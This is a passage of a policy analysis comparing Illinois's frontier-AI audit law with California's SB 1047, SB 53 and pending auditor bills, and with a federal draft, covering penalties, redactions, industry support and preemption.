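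The act also exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two agencies, which suggests that the drafters expected the agencies to have some despite this limit. The Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit, or a company might hand one over. Otherwise, the only outsider able to check the redactions is the next auditor, who is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act.

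### Fines in Illinois

Illinois can fine a company for skipping its audit, publishing a defective report or failing to follow its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt. If Larkfield met the revenue threshold in 2028 and again skipped the repeat biological-weapons test promised in its framework, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million as soon as the audit report appeared. SB 1047 would not have allowed a percentage penalty at that stage.

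After a disaster, SB 1047 would have allowed the larger penalty. If someone used Larkfield's model to injure people, and a court held that the missing test caused the injuries, the penalty for a first violation could have been $15 million. The maximum in Illinois would still be $1 million, though victims could sue under other laws.

The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in at least $500 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit would cost at least about that much. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip the audit in the first year and pay the fine, although the maximum rises to $3 million for a later violation and everyone would notice the missing report.

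The Illinois act's penalties apply only to developers, while SB 1047's would also have applied to auditors. An Illinois auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important might be sued for fraud or lose clients, but would face no penalty under the act.

### Why companies supported it

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315 before Pritzker signed it, according to the California committee's July 2026 analysis. The analysis names no other developer as a supporter. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for federal regulation. In August 2025, it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

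OpenAI may have supported the Illinois act more for the sake of uniform state laws than for its audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism." CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes lobbyists urging legislators towards a "de facto" national standard. A company that already has to publish a framework in California needs to do little more in Illinois than hire an auditor. The Illinois act was also much milder than SB 1047, with no duty of reasonable care and far smaller maximum fines.

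Anthropic's position is easier to explain, because in June 2026 it asked for considerably more than Illinois required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a qualified third party should test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research by AI systems that could speed up the other three. He also wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. His proposal is closer to the certificate in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 than to the yearly audit that replaced it, although the certificate covered the developer's compliance rather than the model's danger.

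Anthropic's accompanying framework was also stricter about redactions than either state's text. The independent evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

### California's bills on standards and registration for auditors

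In 2026, California legislators considered two bills on AI audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would set standards for the audits, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would register the auditors. At the start of July, the Assembly privacy committee was considering SB 813, and AB 1405 was pending in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

As the committee proposed to amend it in July, SB 813 would create a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission by 1 July 2027. The commission would write two kinds of standard:

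- **Minimum compliance standards**, for checking whether an AI system meets the requirements of state law.
- **Advanced safety standards**, for checking whether a system goes well beyond those requirements and follows the best current practice.

Auditors with enough expertise to apply the advanced standards could become "independent verification organizations." The commission would also write the procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register.

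The commission resembles SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models in some ways, but the July text reserved one of the commission's seven seats for an accountant with experience checking AI and other technology systems. None of the board's seats required auditing experience. After the advocacy group Encode objected to the governor's control over appointments, the privacy committee changed the bill so that the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one commissioner.

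The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for every use of AI, from health care to transport. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards were advisory or binding. The committee replied that the commission could set up working groups of specialists, and suggested putting their recommendations through the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that California's standards would conflict with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut.

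The July text of SB 813 did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers some reason to buy one voluntarily. The bill could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

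The 2025 version of the California Legislature's *AB 1405* did not fill the gap. It covered only audits required by another statute, and SB 53 does not require any. A developer that complies with SB 53 could therefore ignore AB 1405's system, much as developers could have ignored the voluntary accreditation in the first drafts of SB 1047.

The Illinois act and the two California bills each contain part of the original provision. Illinois requires an audit but has no official standards for it, while the California bills would provide standards without requiring frontier developers to have an audit. Under both schemes, a company could hire a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit. SB 813's deadline for setting up the commission falls six months before the Illinois requirement begins, so the commission's standards might help define "best practices" in Illinois. But the commission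 might start late or begin with other kinds of AI, and it would write its minimum standards for California law.

### The federal draft and preemption

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations, and would require every large frontier developer to hire one twice a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that these organisations would assess both whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. They would have access to staff as well as documents, which neither SB 1047 nor the Illinois act clearly provides. The centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the Attorney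 General and suspend or revoke the licences of careless auditors. SB 1047 also provided for government approval of auditors until California's legislators removed it in July 2024.

A discussion draft has no legal force, but the Illinois act already provides for a federal law of this kind. It lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements that the state's emergency management agency has officially recognised as equivalent. Those requirements must include independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter. A federal law requiring two audits a year by licensed firms would probably qualify, but one based only on disclosure would not.

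Congress could also override the state laws. An attempt in 2025 to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Illinois audit requirement will begin on schedule unless Congress overrides it, a court blocks it or Illinois changes the law. A developer could meet the requirement for 2028 by hiring an auditor in December of that year, so its first report might not appear until well into 2029.
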